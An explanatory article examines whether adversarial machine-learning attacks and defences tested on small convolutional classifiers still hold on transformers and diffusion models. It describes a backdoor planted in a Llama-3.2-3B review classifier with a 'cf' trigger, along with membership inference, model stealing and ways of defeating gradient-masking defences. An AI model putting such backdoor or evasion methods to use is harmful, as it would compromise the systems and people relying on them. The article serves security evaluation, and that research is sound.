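# Do Attacks and Defences Tested on Older Neural Networks Still Work on Transformers and Diffusion Models?

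## The models, attacks and defences in question

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them. Attackers may try to make a model misread its input, plant hidden behaviour in it, or extract its training data. Much of the experimental evidence comes from small image classifiers such as ResNet-18 and VGG, which are convolutional networks (CNNs), the family that dominated computer vision in the 2010s. The systems now in wide use are mostly transformers, which relate the pieces of a text or an image to one another, and diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025), which presents a software library for testing attacks and defences, states that most research in the area still relies on outdated, though standard, image-classification benchmarks. A result for ResNet-18 may or may not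 hold for a newer kind of model, and judging whether it does requires knowing how the models differ and what the attacks do.

### How the models turn an input into an output

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each possible class. In a CNN, the first layer slides small grids of learned weights, called filters, across the picture. At every position, a filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights and adds up the results. Each filter therefore produces a map, called a channel, of where the pattern it detects occurs. Later layers apply their own filters to the maps from earlier layers.

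*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNet, including small versions for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32-pixel photographs in ten classes. These versions use 3 × 3 filters, and their feature maps shrink from 32 × 32 with 16 channels to 8 × 8 with 64. The network then averages each final map to a single number, and a last layer combines the 64 numbers into ten class scores, which the softmax function converts into probabilities. A ResNet differs from earlier CNNs in its shortcuts, which add a block's input x to the result F(x) that its layers compute. The block outputs F(x) + x, so its layers only have to learn a correction to the input.

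Most ResNets also contain batch normalisation, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced in *Batch Normalization* to speed up training. For each channel, the layer computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the current mini-batch, the small group of training examples being processed together. It then turns each input value x into γ(x − μ)/σ + β, where γ and β are learned. The output for one image therefore depends on the other images in its mini-batch during training. After training, the layer uses fixed averages in place of μ and σ.

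Both parts affect security methods. Several backdoor defences look for suspicious channels and delete them. DP-SGD, a privacy defence, clips each training example's gradient (the slopes showing how the error would change with each weight) and adds noise, which provably limits what the model reveals about any one record. It needs a separate gradient for every example, but batch normalisation makes each example's gradient depend on the rest of the batch. A standard transformer has neither convolutional channels nor batch normalisation, so a method built around either one needs a substitute for that part before anyone can try it on a transformer.

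The vision transformer (ViT) described in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) first cuts a picture into square patches. Cutting a picture of H × W pixels into patches of P × P pixels gives HW/P² patches, so a 224 × 224 picture with 16 × 16 patches gives 196. A learned matrix converts each patch into a vector, the patch token, and the model adds to it a vector marking the patch's position. The model also includes one extra token, the class token, which corresponds to no patch. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the smallest version, and a final layer computes the class scores from the class token alone.

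Inside each layer the tokens exchange information by attention, the operation around which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, designed the original transformer. Every token produces three vectors, a query, a key and a value. The layer compares each query with all the keys, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and returns the correspondingly weighted sum of the values:

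Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where d is the length of a key. Any patch can thus influence any other from the first layer onwards, whereas a 3 × 3 filter connects only neighbours. A CNN has this preference for neighbourhoods built into every layer; a ViT has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data.

A transformer language model does the same with text, splitting it into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turning them into vectors. Its attention layers set the scores of later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, so that each position draws only on what precedes it. The model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which has about 37,000 tokens in the English–German system of Vaswani and colleagues. The program picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. Developers can also replace the output layer with one that gives class scores, as Waheed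 and colleagues did when they used Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with three billion parameters, to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. For an attacker, the main difference from images is that text is discrete, so a word cannot be changed by an imperceptible amount as a pixel can.

Diffusion models learn a different job. In the version of Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, training takes a real image x₀, picks a step t between 1 and 1,000, and mixes in random noise ε:

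xₜ = √aₜ x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) ε

The factor aₜ falls from nearly one to nearly zero as t grows, so xₜ is almost pure noise in the last steps. The network receives xₜ and t and estimates the noise. The denoising loss is the squared difference between the true noise and the estimate, ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖². To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network 1,000 times, removing a little noise each time. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) moved this process into the compressed space of an autoencoder, a network that shrinks images and restores them. It also added attention layers that let a text prompt guide the result.

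Ho and colleagues trained a U-Net, a mostly convolutional network with some attention. "Diffusion" therefore refers to a training task and a sampling procedure, and the network itself may be convolutional or a transformer. Diffusion models do not output class scores, so attacks that rely on those scores must use something else, such as the denoising loss.

### The threats

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model gets it wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes how researchers misled a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on physical signs. The usual measure of robustness is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a specified attack. Waheed and colleagues found that an undefended ResNet had only 3.8 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a standard attack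 that repeatedly adjusts the pixels along the gradient. The best-known defence, adversarial training, adds adversarial examples to the training data with their correct labels. Many other defences seemed to work until someone tested them with an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence.

Attackers outside the laboratory may use much cruder methods. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing detector in which 100 of 4,600 uncertain cases were adversarial. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using any optimisation.

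Poisoning is tampering with training, most often by inserting or altering records. Its best-studied form plants a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) define the poisoning rate as M/N, the number of altered records divided by the size of the training set. A dirty-label attack also changes the labels of those records, while a clean-label attack leaves the labels correct, which makes the tampering harder to notice. A successful attack has a high attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's intended output. It must also keep clean accuracy, the accuracy on ordinary inputs, high enough to avoid suspicion.

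Waheed and colleagues poisoned the film-review classifier by inserting the meaningless string "cf" into 67 of its 67,349 training reviews and giving them all the same label. The resulting model assigned that label to 98 per cent of the test reviews containing "cf", while its accuracy on clean reviews stayed within a percentage point of an unpoisoned model's. With six poisoned reviews, the attack success rate averaged only 19 per cent and varied widely between runs.

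Membership inference means deciding whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a model was trained on a clinic's patient files, learning that someone's record was among them may reveal an illness. The attack works because models tend to fit their training records better than others. LiRA is one strong version, in which the attacker trains many imitation models, half with the record and half without, and checks which half the real model resembles.

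Average accuracy is a poor measure here because it doesn't distinguish an attack that is slightly better than guessing on every record from one that is nearly certain about a few. Researchers therefore prefer the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, which is the share of training records an attack identifies while wrongly flagging very few others. In its original evaluation on a CIFAR-10 ResNet, LiRA had a balanced accuracy of only 63.8 per cent, but it identified 8.4 per cent of the training records at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, 84 times what guessing would achieve.

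Data reconstruction goes further and recovers the content of training data. Some attacks obtain only an average record for a class, such as a blurred composite face, but gradient inversion aims to recover individual records. It applies to federated learning, in which participants keep their data and send gradients to a central server. *How Does a Deep Learning Model Architecture Impact Its Privacy?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker at the server who starts from a dummy image, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the image until that gradient matches the one a participant sent. Researchers score the result by its pixel error or its visual similarity to the original. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) agrees with several earlier reviews that realistic settings constrain the attack far more than the first demonstrations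 implied.

In model stealing, or model extraction, an attacker sends inputs to a model, records its answers and trains a copy on them. Researchers measure success by fidelity, the share of inputs on which the copy and the original agree. When Waheed and colleagues tested the attack on VGG classifiers of face photographs, fidelity was about 94 per cent and the copies were practically as accurate as the originals. Defences against it mostly help an owner prove the theft afterwards, by hiding watermarks in the training data or comparing the two models' behaviour.

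### What the attacker can reach

All these figures depend on how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture, weights and training data. White-box tests assume such an unusually well-informed attacker to find the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and observe outputs. Some services return a score for every class, while others return only the winning label. NIST calls the wide range between white-box and black-box access grey-box, where an attacker might know the architecture but not the weights.

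Defenders also differ in what they can access. A company that downloads a finished model can inspect its weights but may never see the training data, so it cannot use defences that clean the data or change the training. Abad and colleagues therefore sort defences by whether they act before, during or after training.

### Two meanings of "transfer"

Researchers say that an attack "transfers" in two senses, and the difference matters whenever someone cites a result as evidence about a newer model.

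In one sense, transferability is the degree to which adversarial examples made on model A, to which the attacker has full access, also fool model B. It varies widely between CNNs and transformers. *Vision Transformers* (2025), a study of adversarial patches (conspicuous patterns placed in a scene), found that patches designed for CNNs fooled transformer classifiers between 40 and nearly 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model. *NAT* (2025) trained its attack on VGG16 and allowed ten attempts per image. The attack fooled other convolutional models 94 per cent of the time and transformers 45 per cent of the time. Transferability also depends on how model A was trained. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that examples made on adversarially trained models fooled other models more often than examples made on ordinarily trained ones, both within each family and between the two families.

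The other sense concerns methods. An attack or defence carries over if its algorithm, run afresh on model B with whatever access it requires, performs about as well as originally reported. For example, ONION defends against text backdoors by deleting words that a language model rates as out of place. In its original evaluation, on much smaller language models, it cut ASR on film reviews from nearly 100 per cent to single or low double digits. On Llama-3.2-3B, Waheed and colleagues measured an ASR of 7 to 8 per cent with ONION, and accuracy fell by about two points. ONION edits the text rather than the network, which may be why changing the network mattered so little.

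Anyone judging an old result needs to know whether it carries over to newer models. Transferability is stronger evidence when an attack transfers than when it doesn't. If patches made on a CNN fool a transformer, the transformer is vulnerable to such patches. A failure shows little, because the same algorithm might succeed if the attacker ran it on the transformer directly. Testing whether attacks transfer also doesn't show whether a defence would work on the new model.

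### Five differences in one phrase

"Older architecture" is a misleading label, because a typical test model from the older literature differs from a current one in size, training data, training recipe and task as well as architecture. The training recipe includes the optimiser, schedule, data augmentation, pretraining and regularisation. Even two image classifiers can differ greatly.

| | CIFAR-10 ResNets of He and colleagues | Vision transformers of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, largest training set |
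|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 3 × 3 filters, batch normalisation | Patch tokens, attention |
| Size | 0.27 to 1.7 million parameters for 20 to 110 layers | 86 to 632 million parameters |
| Training data | 50,000 small images | 303 million high-resolution images, then the images of the final task |
| Training recipe | Stochastic gradient descent, mini-batches of 128, no pretraining | Adam optimiser, mini-batches of 4,096, pretraining followed by fine-tuning |
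| Task | 10 classes | 18,000 classes, then the classes of the final task |

With a language model or a diffusion model the task changes altogether, from naming a picture to continuing a text or removing noise.

Any of the five can change a result by itself. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that the amount of training data can reverse a ranking. ViTs trained on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet were a few points less accurate than comparable ResNets, but they matched or beat them when trained on 14 to 300 million images. The task can also change a result. Waheed and colleagues reconstructed average faces with about twice the pixel error of an earlier study that used the same attack, the same photographs and a similar network. They attribute the difference to their classifier having two classes instead of the earlier study's eight, so that each average blended more varied faces.

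Tests often change several things at once, which makes it hard to tell why the results differ. The attack that left a ResNet with 3.8 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 left VGG models with 9 to 10 per cent on face photographs. Waheed and colleagues suspect that the larger dataset explains the difference, but the network and the number of classes had also changed. Other tests change too little. *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (2026) re-ran GradLock, a data-leak attack, on ViT and on Swin, a variant that computes attention within shifting windows, and obtained results in line with those on CNNs. However, the reported Swin results come from handwritten digits and a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They support the claim that the attack survives a change of architecture, but don't show whether it would work with the data and scale of a current system.

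Zhang and colleagues compared privacy attacks on convolutional networks and transformers in a way that partly separated the effect of architecture from the effects of model size and training. They paired models of similar size, such as ResNet-50 with 23.5 million parameters and a small Swin transformer with 27.5 million, and trained both with the same recipe. They left out diffusion models, reasoning that generative models face different privacy attacks.

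## Which models published studies use, and why

### What researchers have counted

The largest recent count, by Abad and colleagues, covers backdoor defences. They read every paper on the subject from nine leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025, plus two influential papers from elsewhere. Over 73 per cent of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits. About 20 per cent were tested on ImageNet. ResNets were the most common models, followed by VGG and the ViT family, then custom-built CNNs and DenseNet, another convolutional design. A typical paper used three datasets and one to three types of model, so a paper that used CIFAR-10 may also have used a harder dataset.

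These habits persisted after vision transformers (ViTs) appeared. Of the 181 conference papers in the sample, 135 were published in 2023 or later. Even if all 48 older papers (including the two additions) used MNIST or CIFAR-10, so did at least 86 of the 135 newer ones, nearly two-thirds. ViTs rank third among the models, but Abad and colleagues also describe transformers as largely unexplored in this literature, which suggests a distant third. The five attacks that researchers most often test against are also old. The newest dates from 2021, as does the newest of the five defences they most often use for comparison.

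An earlier review, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), analysed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, that four security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Of these papers, 89 per cent considered only neural networks, 63 per cent used image data and 80 per cent ran their experiments on benchmarks. Only 20 per cent experimented on real machine-learning systems, and 5 per cent dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection. Image benchmarks therefore dominated, but these figures don't show which network architectures the papers used.

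For *SecurityNet*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 910 image classifiers with public weights, including 245 "security models" from recent conference papers on trustworthy machine learning. Most of the 245 were trained on small datasets: CIFAR-10, its 100-class counterpart CIFAR-100, or SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Most also used simple, popular architectures such as ResNet-18 and VGG-16, and the five most common families were all convolutional. The sample leans heavily towards adversarial examples because the team found no public models from papers on membership inference or model stealing, and chose to exclude models with planted backdoors.

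The other 665 models in the collection came mostly from software libraries, competitions and research outside security. Their five most common families were also convolutional, so security researchers were not unusual in choosing CNNs, at least up to 2022, when the newest architecture in the collection appeared. The two groups of models differed more in their data and training. ImageNet was the most common dataset among the 665, and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 these models were more accurate than security models of similar architecture. Adversarial training may account for part of that gap, since it tends to lower accuracy on ordinary images. Zhang, Li and colleagues also report that the CIFAR-100 models in well-known papers on membership inference and model stealing averaged 69.0 per cent accuracy, against 78.5 per cent for the general-purpose ones. Adversarial training is a less likely reason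 for this second gap, which they attribute to limited tuning.

Studies of model stealing also tend to use older networks. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a review of 47 papers, found that the most common target was ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and LeNet, a small CNN from the 1990s, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Thirteen of the papers used custom CNNs.

Researchers were complaining about unrepresentative test models before the ViT was introduced. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) tabulates the datasets and models used for 48 defences, or groups of defences, against adversarial examples. Of the 47 entries that list a dataset, 39 include MNIST or CIFAR-10 and 14 include ImageNet or a part of it. Many of the networks had fewer than ten layers. Serban and colleagues recommended testing on state-of-the-art models, such as a residual network trained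 on ImageNet. The ResNet did become the standard test model, but often in a small version trained on small images, and it remained the standard after it was no longer state of the art.

### Where the picture has changed

As of 2026, AI security research covers language models as well as older image classifiers. Abad and colleagues found that images remain the most common kind of data in backdoor defence, but that text has received more attention since 2022. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) draws on 16 systematic reviews and 21 other surveys. Several of these focus on language models, including work on membership inference and on guardrails against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety rules. One of the reviews describes a surge of membership-inference research after the release of the GPT models. None of these works gives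 the share of all current security papers that study language models.

The software is also changing. An earlier version of AMULET supported only images and tables, and Waheed and colleagues wrote that most of its modules were designed for architectures that are now obsolete. They added Llama experiments in a later version, and needed only three new modules to support text.

By contrast, the old set-up is easy to find in recent work on image classifiers. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) uses ResNet-18 on CIFAR images as its main target. *LeakBoost* (2026) presents another membership-inference attack and tests it on ResNet-18, DenseNet, a "lightweight" ViT and AlexNet, the CNN that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. *MAUI* (2025), on reconstructing private data in federated learning, uses three small CNNs for CIFAR-10, and two larger CNNs and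 a ViT for ImageNet.

A list of the architectures a study uses can mislead because it doesn't show how the models were trained. *LeakBoost*, for example, trains its ViT from scratch on fewer than 25,000 small images, whereas vision transformers in practical use are usually pretrained on far more images.

### Computing cost

The best-documented reason that studies still use small models is the amount of computing larger ones need. Zhang, Li and colleagues state that researchers generally train a few simple networks because advanced ones demand so much computing. They are speaking as people in the field, not reporting a survey of researchers' motives, but Abad and colleagues suggest the same reason, and their own experience supports it. Their 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing, or about an hour and a half each, even after they had excluded two of the defences and every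 run that timed out.

Many security experiments need far more compute than training a single model. The original evaluation of the membership-inference attack LiRA used 256 imitation models. Adversarial training constructs new adversarial examples at every update, commonly in about ten steps.

A convolutional layer multiplies each weight once at every position of the filter. The usual CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-18, for which *MAUI* lists 11.1 million weights, needs about 0.56 billion multiplications per image across all its layers. A base-size ViT has about 86 million weights and applies nearly all of them to each of its 197 tokens, so it needs about 17 billion multiplications per image, some 30 times as many. ImageNet also has 26 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, so one pass of the ViT through ImageNet takes roughly 800 times as much computing as one pass of ResNet-18 through CIFAR-10.

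The total for a training run is approximately

operations = 6 × multiplications per image × images × passes

The factor is six because each multiplication comes with an addition, and calculating the gradients takes about twice as much computation as producing the output. The table assumes 200 passes through the data and a single processor that sustains 100 trillion operations per second.

| Experiment | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | ViT on ImageNet |
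|---|---|---|
| One ordinary training run | 6 minutes | 3 days |
| Adversarial training with 10 attack steps | 1 hour | 34 days |
| 256 imitation models | 12 hours | 13 months |
| 256 adversarially trained imitation models | 5½ days | 12 years |

Each attack step runs the network forwards and backwards, so an update with ten attack steps takes up to eleven times as much computation as an ordinary one. Training the 256 imitation models takes as much computation as 128 full training runs, because each model learns from only half of the data. The last row applies to a researcher testing whether adversarial training makes a model leak more about its training records. The imitation models have to resemble the target, so they need adversarial training too.

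These are estimates of the arithmetic required, so measured times would differ. The gap would be narrower if the small networks used only part of a large processor's capacity, as they often do. It would be wider if a ViT needed more than 200 passes, which it may. Using more processors shortens training time but doesn't reduce the total computation. Researchers can avoid most of that computation by fine-tuning a pretrained ViT, but a membership test on such a model usually covers only the fine-tuning data.

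Limited compute is therefore a strong explanation for the choice of model in studies that train models repeatedly, such as those on membership inference with imitation models or defences that act during training. It is a weaker explanation for studies of attacks on already trained models, which researchers can download. It also doesn't explain why backdoor studies use such old attacks, since running a recent attack on ResNet-18 need not take more compute than running one from 2017.

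### Comparison with earlier results

The need to compare results better explains why studies still use old attacks. A researcher who proposes a new method has to show that it beats earlier ones, and the easiest way is to repeat the experiments used to test them. *LeakBoost* follows LiRA's data split and training procedure, and cites ResNet-18's wide use in robustness and privacy research as the reason for including it. Abad and colleagues also accept that the dominance of CIFAR-10 makes studies easier to compare.

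An earlier paper's results on CIFAR-10 helped Waheed and colleagues check their code. Their robust accuracy was 3.8 per cent, just above the earlier paper's range of 0.8 to 3.5 per cent, and they concluded that the code worked. They had no equivalent figure for face photographs.

Two papers that both report "ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10" may not be comparable. For example, the two membership-inference papers from 2026 use different amounts of training data. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* trains each target model on 30,000 images, half of the combined training and test sets. *LeakBoost* trains each on 23,750, which is half of the training set, less a portion held back for validation. The amount of training data affects overfitting, and therefore the attack's success, so this difference could change the results.

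Other papers leave out details needed for a comparison. Of the 47 papers on model stealing, six gave incomplete information about the target model, and only seven stated whether it was trained from scratch or from pretrained weights. If researchers kept to old models mainly to allow comparison, they would presumably report these details more carefully. Habit probably plays a part, although nobody appears to have measured how much.

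### Software and available models

Software libraries may reinforce the habit of testing on older networks. The default settings in AMULET give reasonable results for a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 or on face photographs. The library accepts any model written in the PyTorch framework, so plugging in a transformer is easy. But Waheed and colleagues doubt that the older algorithms would then perform as expected, so a user who wants a quick and reliable result has a reason to stay with VGG.

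No study in this literature measures how often defaults decide which model a researcher uses, so their influence remains a conjecture. Published research also influences which models libraries include. Waheed and colleagues built AMULET around old architectures because earlier studies had used them. They favoured algorithms with open-source code and analyses in several peer-reviewed articles. Those analyses take time to appear, so a library built on this principle will always trail the research.

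Ready-made models have a similar effect. RobustBench, a public benchmark, compares defences on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and distributes the defended models, according to *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025). That study took 17 undefended CIFAR-10 models from a single public code repository and 81 more from PyTorch. It dropped nine models because at least one of its attacks didn't work on them. In some cases the attack required further training, which the model's design didn't allow. Excluding such models is reasonable in a comparison of attacks, but it favours architectures that existing tools can handle.

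Access to code has probably improved. Apruzzese and colleagues found public code for 51 per cent of their papers from 2019 to 2021, while Abad and colleagues found it for about 80 per cent of the backdoor defences. The samples differ in subject and venue as well as date, so the rise may be smaller than it looks. Published code makes an old experiment easier to repeat, but it makes a new one easier only if the code also runs on a new kind of model.

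Old networks no longer have as clear an advantage in availability, because anyone can download pretrained transformers. Zhang, Li and colleagues point out that Amazon has built some of them into its SageMaker service. They recommend testing on public models because someone else has already trained and tuned them. This advice suits attacks on finished classifiers but doesn't help with defences that change the training process. Researchers who want to repeat an earlier membership-inference experiment on the same target model also usually have to train it again, since the team found no published copies of such models.

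Researchers have limited access to the most capable commercial systems. Many standard attacks require the model's weights, which the companies don't release. Apruzzese and colleagues note that outsiders often cannot observe the models inside working products, and sometimes cannot access them at all.

### Clear problems and publication incentives

Image classification also has an unusually clear definition of success. For an image x with the correct label y, an adversarial example is any image x′ that satisfies

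f(x′) ≠ y and max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

where f is the classifier, i runs over the pixel values and ε is the largest change allowed to any of them. Two researchers who agree on the model, the images and ε can check each other's work exactly. Some critics argue that security problems for language models are much harder to pin down in this way.

Serban and colleagues restricted their survey to recognising objects in images, partly because most publications did so and partly because the examples are easier to understand. That clarity may explain why researchers kept working on image classifiers, but it doesn't explain why they kept using small CNNs such as ResNet-18, since the problem is defined the same way for a large ViT.

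Publication incentives could be such a reason. The systematic reviews that Zhang examined cite 644 papers on attacks and 518 on defences. Of the cited papers from security venues, 189 are on attacks and 90 are on defences. Zhang argues that reviewers hold the two to different standards. An attack can count as a contribution if it breaks one version of one model under favourable conditions, whereas people expect a defence to work across many models and datasets and against attackers who adapt to it.

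Zhang doesn't discuss which models researchers choose, so any link to old architectures is an inference. It is plausible for attacks, because if breaking one model is enough, an author may as well choose one that takes little compute. For defences, a demand for breadth should instead push authors towards more varied models, but the backdoor literature shows little sign of this. Most backdoor defences are tested on one to three types of model, and only about 58 per cent of the papers consider an adaptive attacker (67 per cent at security conferences and 55 per cent at AI conferences). Perhaps defences are held to the stricter standard mainly after publication, when other researchers try to break them.

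### What small models are good for

Small models have scientific advantages as well as practical ones. The most basic is that researchers can repeat experiments more often, which shows how much of a result is due to chance. By the estimate above, the computing that trains one ViT on ImageNet would train about 800 ResNets on CIFAR-10. In the Llama experiment with six poisoned reviews, the attack success rate in individual runs ranged from 2.1 to 33.9 per cent, so a researcher who ran it only once might have reported either figure. Waheed and colleagues repeated their baseline experiments on image classifiers ten times, which would take a great deal of computing with a large model.

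When runs take little compute, researchers can also change one thing at a time. Abad and colleagues could try several poisoning rates with each combination of attack, defence, dataset and architecture, and include runs without an attack to see how the defences affected a clean model. Such experiments can settle questions about causes. In 2018, for example, several papers had suggested that networks with more capacity resist adversarial examples better, but Serban and colleagues knew of none that had isolated the effect of capacity. A natural way to start is to compare small networks that differ only in width.

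Small models have been most valuable for refuting defences. Serban and colleagues marked 37 of their 48 entries as defeated and only two as undefeated, with no verdict on the other nine. Much of this work needed no large models. For instance, Carlini and Wagner used a strong iterative attack to show that seven methods for detecting adversarial examples were far less effective than their inventors had reported. Most of these methods had been tested on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or similarly modest data, so repeating the tests took little computation.

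The label "defeated" needs some care, because it covers the form of adversarial training that Madry and colleagues proposed in 2017, which remains a standard defence. The attack that led to this label used a different measure of the size of a change from the one the defence was built for. It showed that the defence's scope was narrow, but left its original claim largely intact.

### When a small test predicts a large one

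When a defence fails on a small model because of a flaw in the method itself, it is likely to fail on a large one too. Some defences make the gradient useless to an attacker, for instance by adding a preprocessing step that has no gradient or by changing the input at random. One study found this problem, known as obfuscated gradients, in seven of nine defences from a single 2018 conference. An attacker can get around such a defence by replacing the preprocessing step with a smooth approximation, or by averaging over many random draws. Neither technique depends on the classifier behind the defence, so there is no reason to expect the defence to start working on a larger network or a transformer.

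A failure is much less informative when the small model or its data may be the cause. The network might lack the capacity to learn both the task and the defence, or the dataset might have too few examples for the defence to work. For example, Abad and colleagues found that the backdoor defence Metasift cut accuracy on CIFAR-100 to single digits against one difficult trigger, yet it was the only defence they tested that scaled to ImageNet.

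A defence's success on a small model predicts less, because it can mislead in more ways. The defence may rely on a part that the larger model lacks. Abad and colleagues suggest that some backdoor defences may exploit the residual blocks of ResNets or other features of simple CNNs. The defence may also need too much computation at full size. One method in the survey by Serban and colleagues can prove that no small change to the input will alter a prediction, but it applies only to networks with very few layers, and the calculation may become intractable when more are added. Finally, the test may have been too easy. Serban and colleagues attribute many inflated results to simple datasets and single-step attacks.

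A numerical example shows why failing a test on a small model can be stronger evidence than passing it. Suppose that 90 per cent of the defences that would work on a large model pass the test, and that 60 per cent of those that wouldn't work also pass. These figures are invented, but the record of broken defences suggests that false passes are common. If we give a new defence a 50 per cent chance of working before we test it, a pass raises that chance only to 60 per cent, while a failure lowers it to 20 per cent. If a stronger, adaptive attack reduced the share of ineffective defences that pass from 60 to 20 per cent, a pass on the same small model would raise the chance to 82 per cent.

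The same caution applies to attacks that succeed on small models. Waheed and colleagues reproduced LiRA's results on a deliberately overfitted ResNet-18, but found that a well-trained face-photo classifier was not susceptible to the attack. Zhang, Li and colleagues found model stealing ineffective against a classifier with 145 million parameters, though this was also a CNN.

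## How to test a published result on a newer model

To find out whether a published attack or defence works on a newer model, researchers have to run it on that model and compare the results with the original ones. The comparison is easy to get wrong because a coding error, a badly trained model or a weak attack can produce the same numbers as a real difference between architectures. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give detailed advice on testing defences against adversarial examples, and most of it also applies when the model changes. They warn against using their checklist mechanically, because some useless defences would pass every item, while adversarial training, one of the strongest defences they knew of, doesn't satisfy all of them.

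### State the claim and reproduce it

A claim can be tested only if it is precise enough to be proved false. An example is the claim that a ResNet-18 trained with a particular method correctly classifies 48 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images when a white-box attacker may change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. "This method makes classifiers robust" is too vague. The precise version includes a threat model, meaning the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. An attack outside the threat model can show that a claim is narrow but doesn't refute it, as with the supposed defeat of adversarial training described earlier.

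Switching to a newer model can unintentionally change the threat model. Researchers commonly use a per-pixel limit of 8/255 for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But a 224 × 224 image has 49 times as many pixels as a 32 × 32 one, so the same limit allows a perturbation with up to seven times the Euclidean length, about 12.2 instead of 1.7. If a defence does worse on a ViT with large images than on a ResNet with small ones, the image size may be the reason. Testing the ResNet on the large images would help show whether it is.

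The next step is to repeat the original experiment on the original network. Otherwise, a poor result on the new model could come from a mistake in the code. Reproduction can take longer than everything else. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues mention a team that spent five times as long re-implementing the defences from one 2018 conference as attacking them. For *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark of automated attacks, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) selected 211 defence papers with public code but could run the code from only 46. Most failures came from outdated software libraries or missing instructions, so they don't imply that the papers were wrong. If the code runs but gives a figure well outside the published range, the tester should find out why before going on.

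Matching the published figure doesn't prove that the original claim was right, since the original attack may have been too weak. The tester should run any stronger attack on both the older network and the transformer. A defence that fails on both probably never worked, so its failure on the transformer isn't caused by the change in architecture.

### List what the method assumes

Some methods need batch normalisation or convolutional channels, as explained earlier, and others depend on the size of the input or output. Zhang, Li and colleagues found an example when testing attacks on the public models in their SecurityNet collection. One membership-inference attack trains a small network to recognise training records from the target's class scores. It did poorly on ImageNet models when it received all 1,000 scores. Its AUC (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) rose by 5.1 per cent on average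 when it received only the three highest. Earlier work on datasets with fewer classes had found no difference between the two versions.

A method may run without an error message but do little or nothing, which makes the failure easy to miss. For example, ViT code often uses a convolution to cut the picture into patches, so a defence that searches for convolutional layers to prune may find only that one and stop. The signs are a very short running time and model outputs that hardly change.

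If the newer model lacks a part that the method uses, substituting another part changes the method, for instance by pruning attention heads instead of channels. The result then applies only to the modified version. If that version fails, a better substitute might still work.

### Choose the new model and match its training

It helps to test two new models. One should be the model whose security matters in practice. The other should differ from the original network in architecture and as little else as possible, so that the tester can tell what caused any change in the result.

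Both models need to be properly trained. An under-trained model has lower clean accuracy than others get with the same architecture and data, and it can reverse a result. Among the well-trained CIFAR-10 classifiers in SecurityNet, model stealing worked less well on more accurate targets, with a correlation of −0.69 between target accuracy and stealing success. Among poorly trained classifiers from security research, the correlation was +0.998. The poorly trained models also seemed less vulnerable to membership inference than other models that overfitted to a similar degree, so testing on them would underestimate the risk.

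Even two well-trained models may have had different training recipes. Suppose a paper reports 48 per cent robust accuracy for a defence on a ResNet trained with an old recipe, and a tester measures 57 per cent for the same defence on a ViT trained with a new recipe. The nine-point gain could come from the architecture, the recipe or both. To separate their effects, the tester also needs to try the defence on a ResNet trained with the new recipe and a ViT trained with the old one.

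| Hypothetical robust accuracy | Old recipe | New recipe | Gain from new recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 48% | 56% | 8 points |
| ViT | 47% | 57% | 10 points |
| Gain from ViT | −1 point | 1 point | |

Switching to the new training recipe adds nine points on average across the two architectures, while switching to the ViT makes no difference on average across the two recipes. The gain that seemed to come from the architecture came from the recipe, so the owner of an old ResNet could get nearly all of it by retraining the model with the new recipe.

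If the ResNet had stayed at 48 per cent with the new recipe and the ViT had reached 57 per cent with the old one, the gain would have come from the architecture. If both of these models had scored 48 per cent, the gain would have required the new architecture and the new recipe together.

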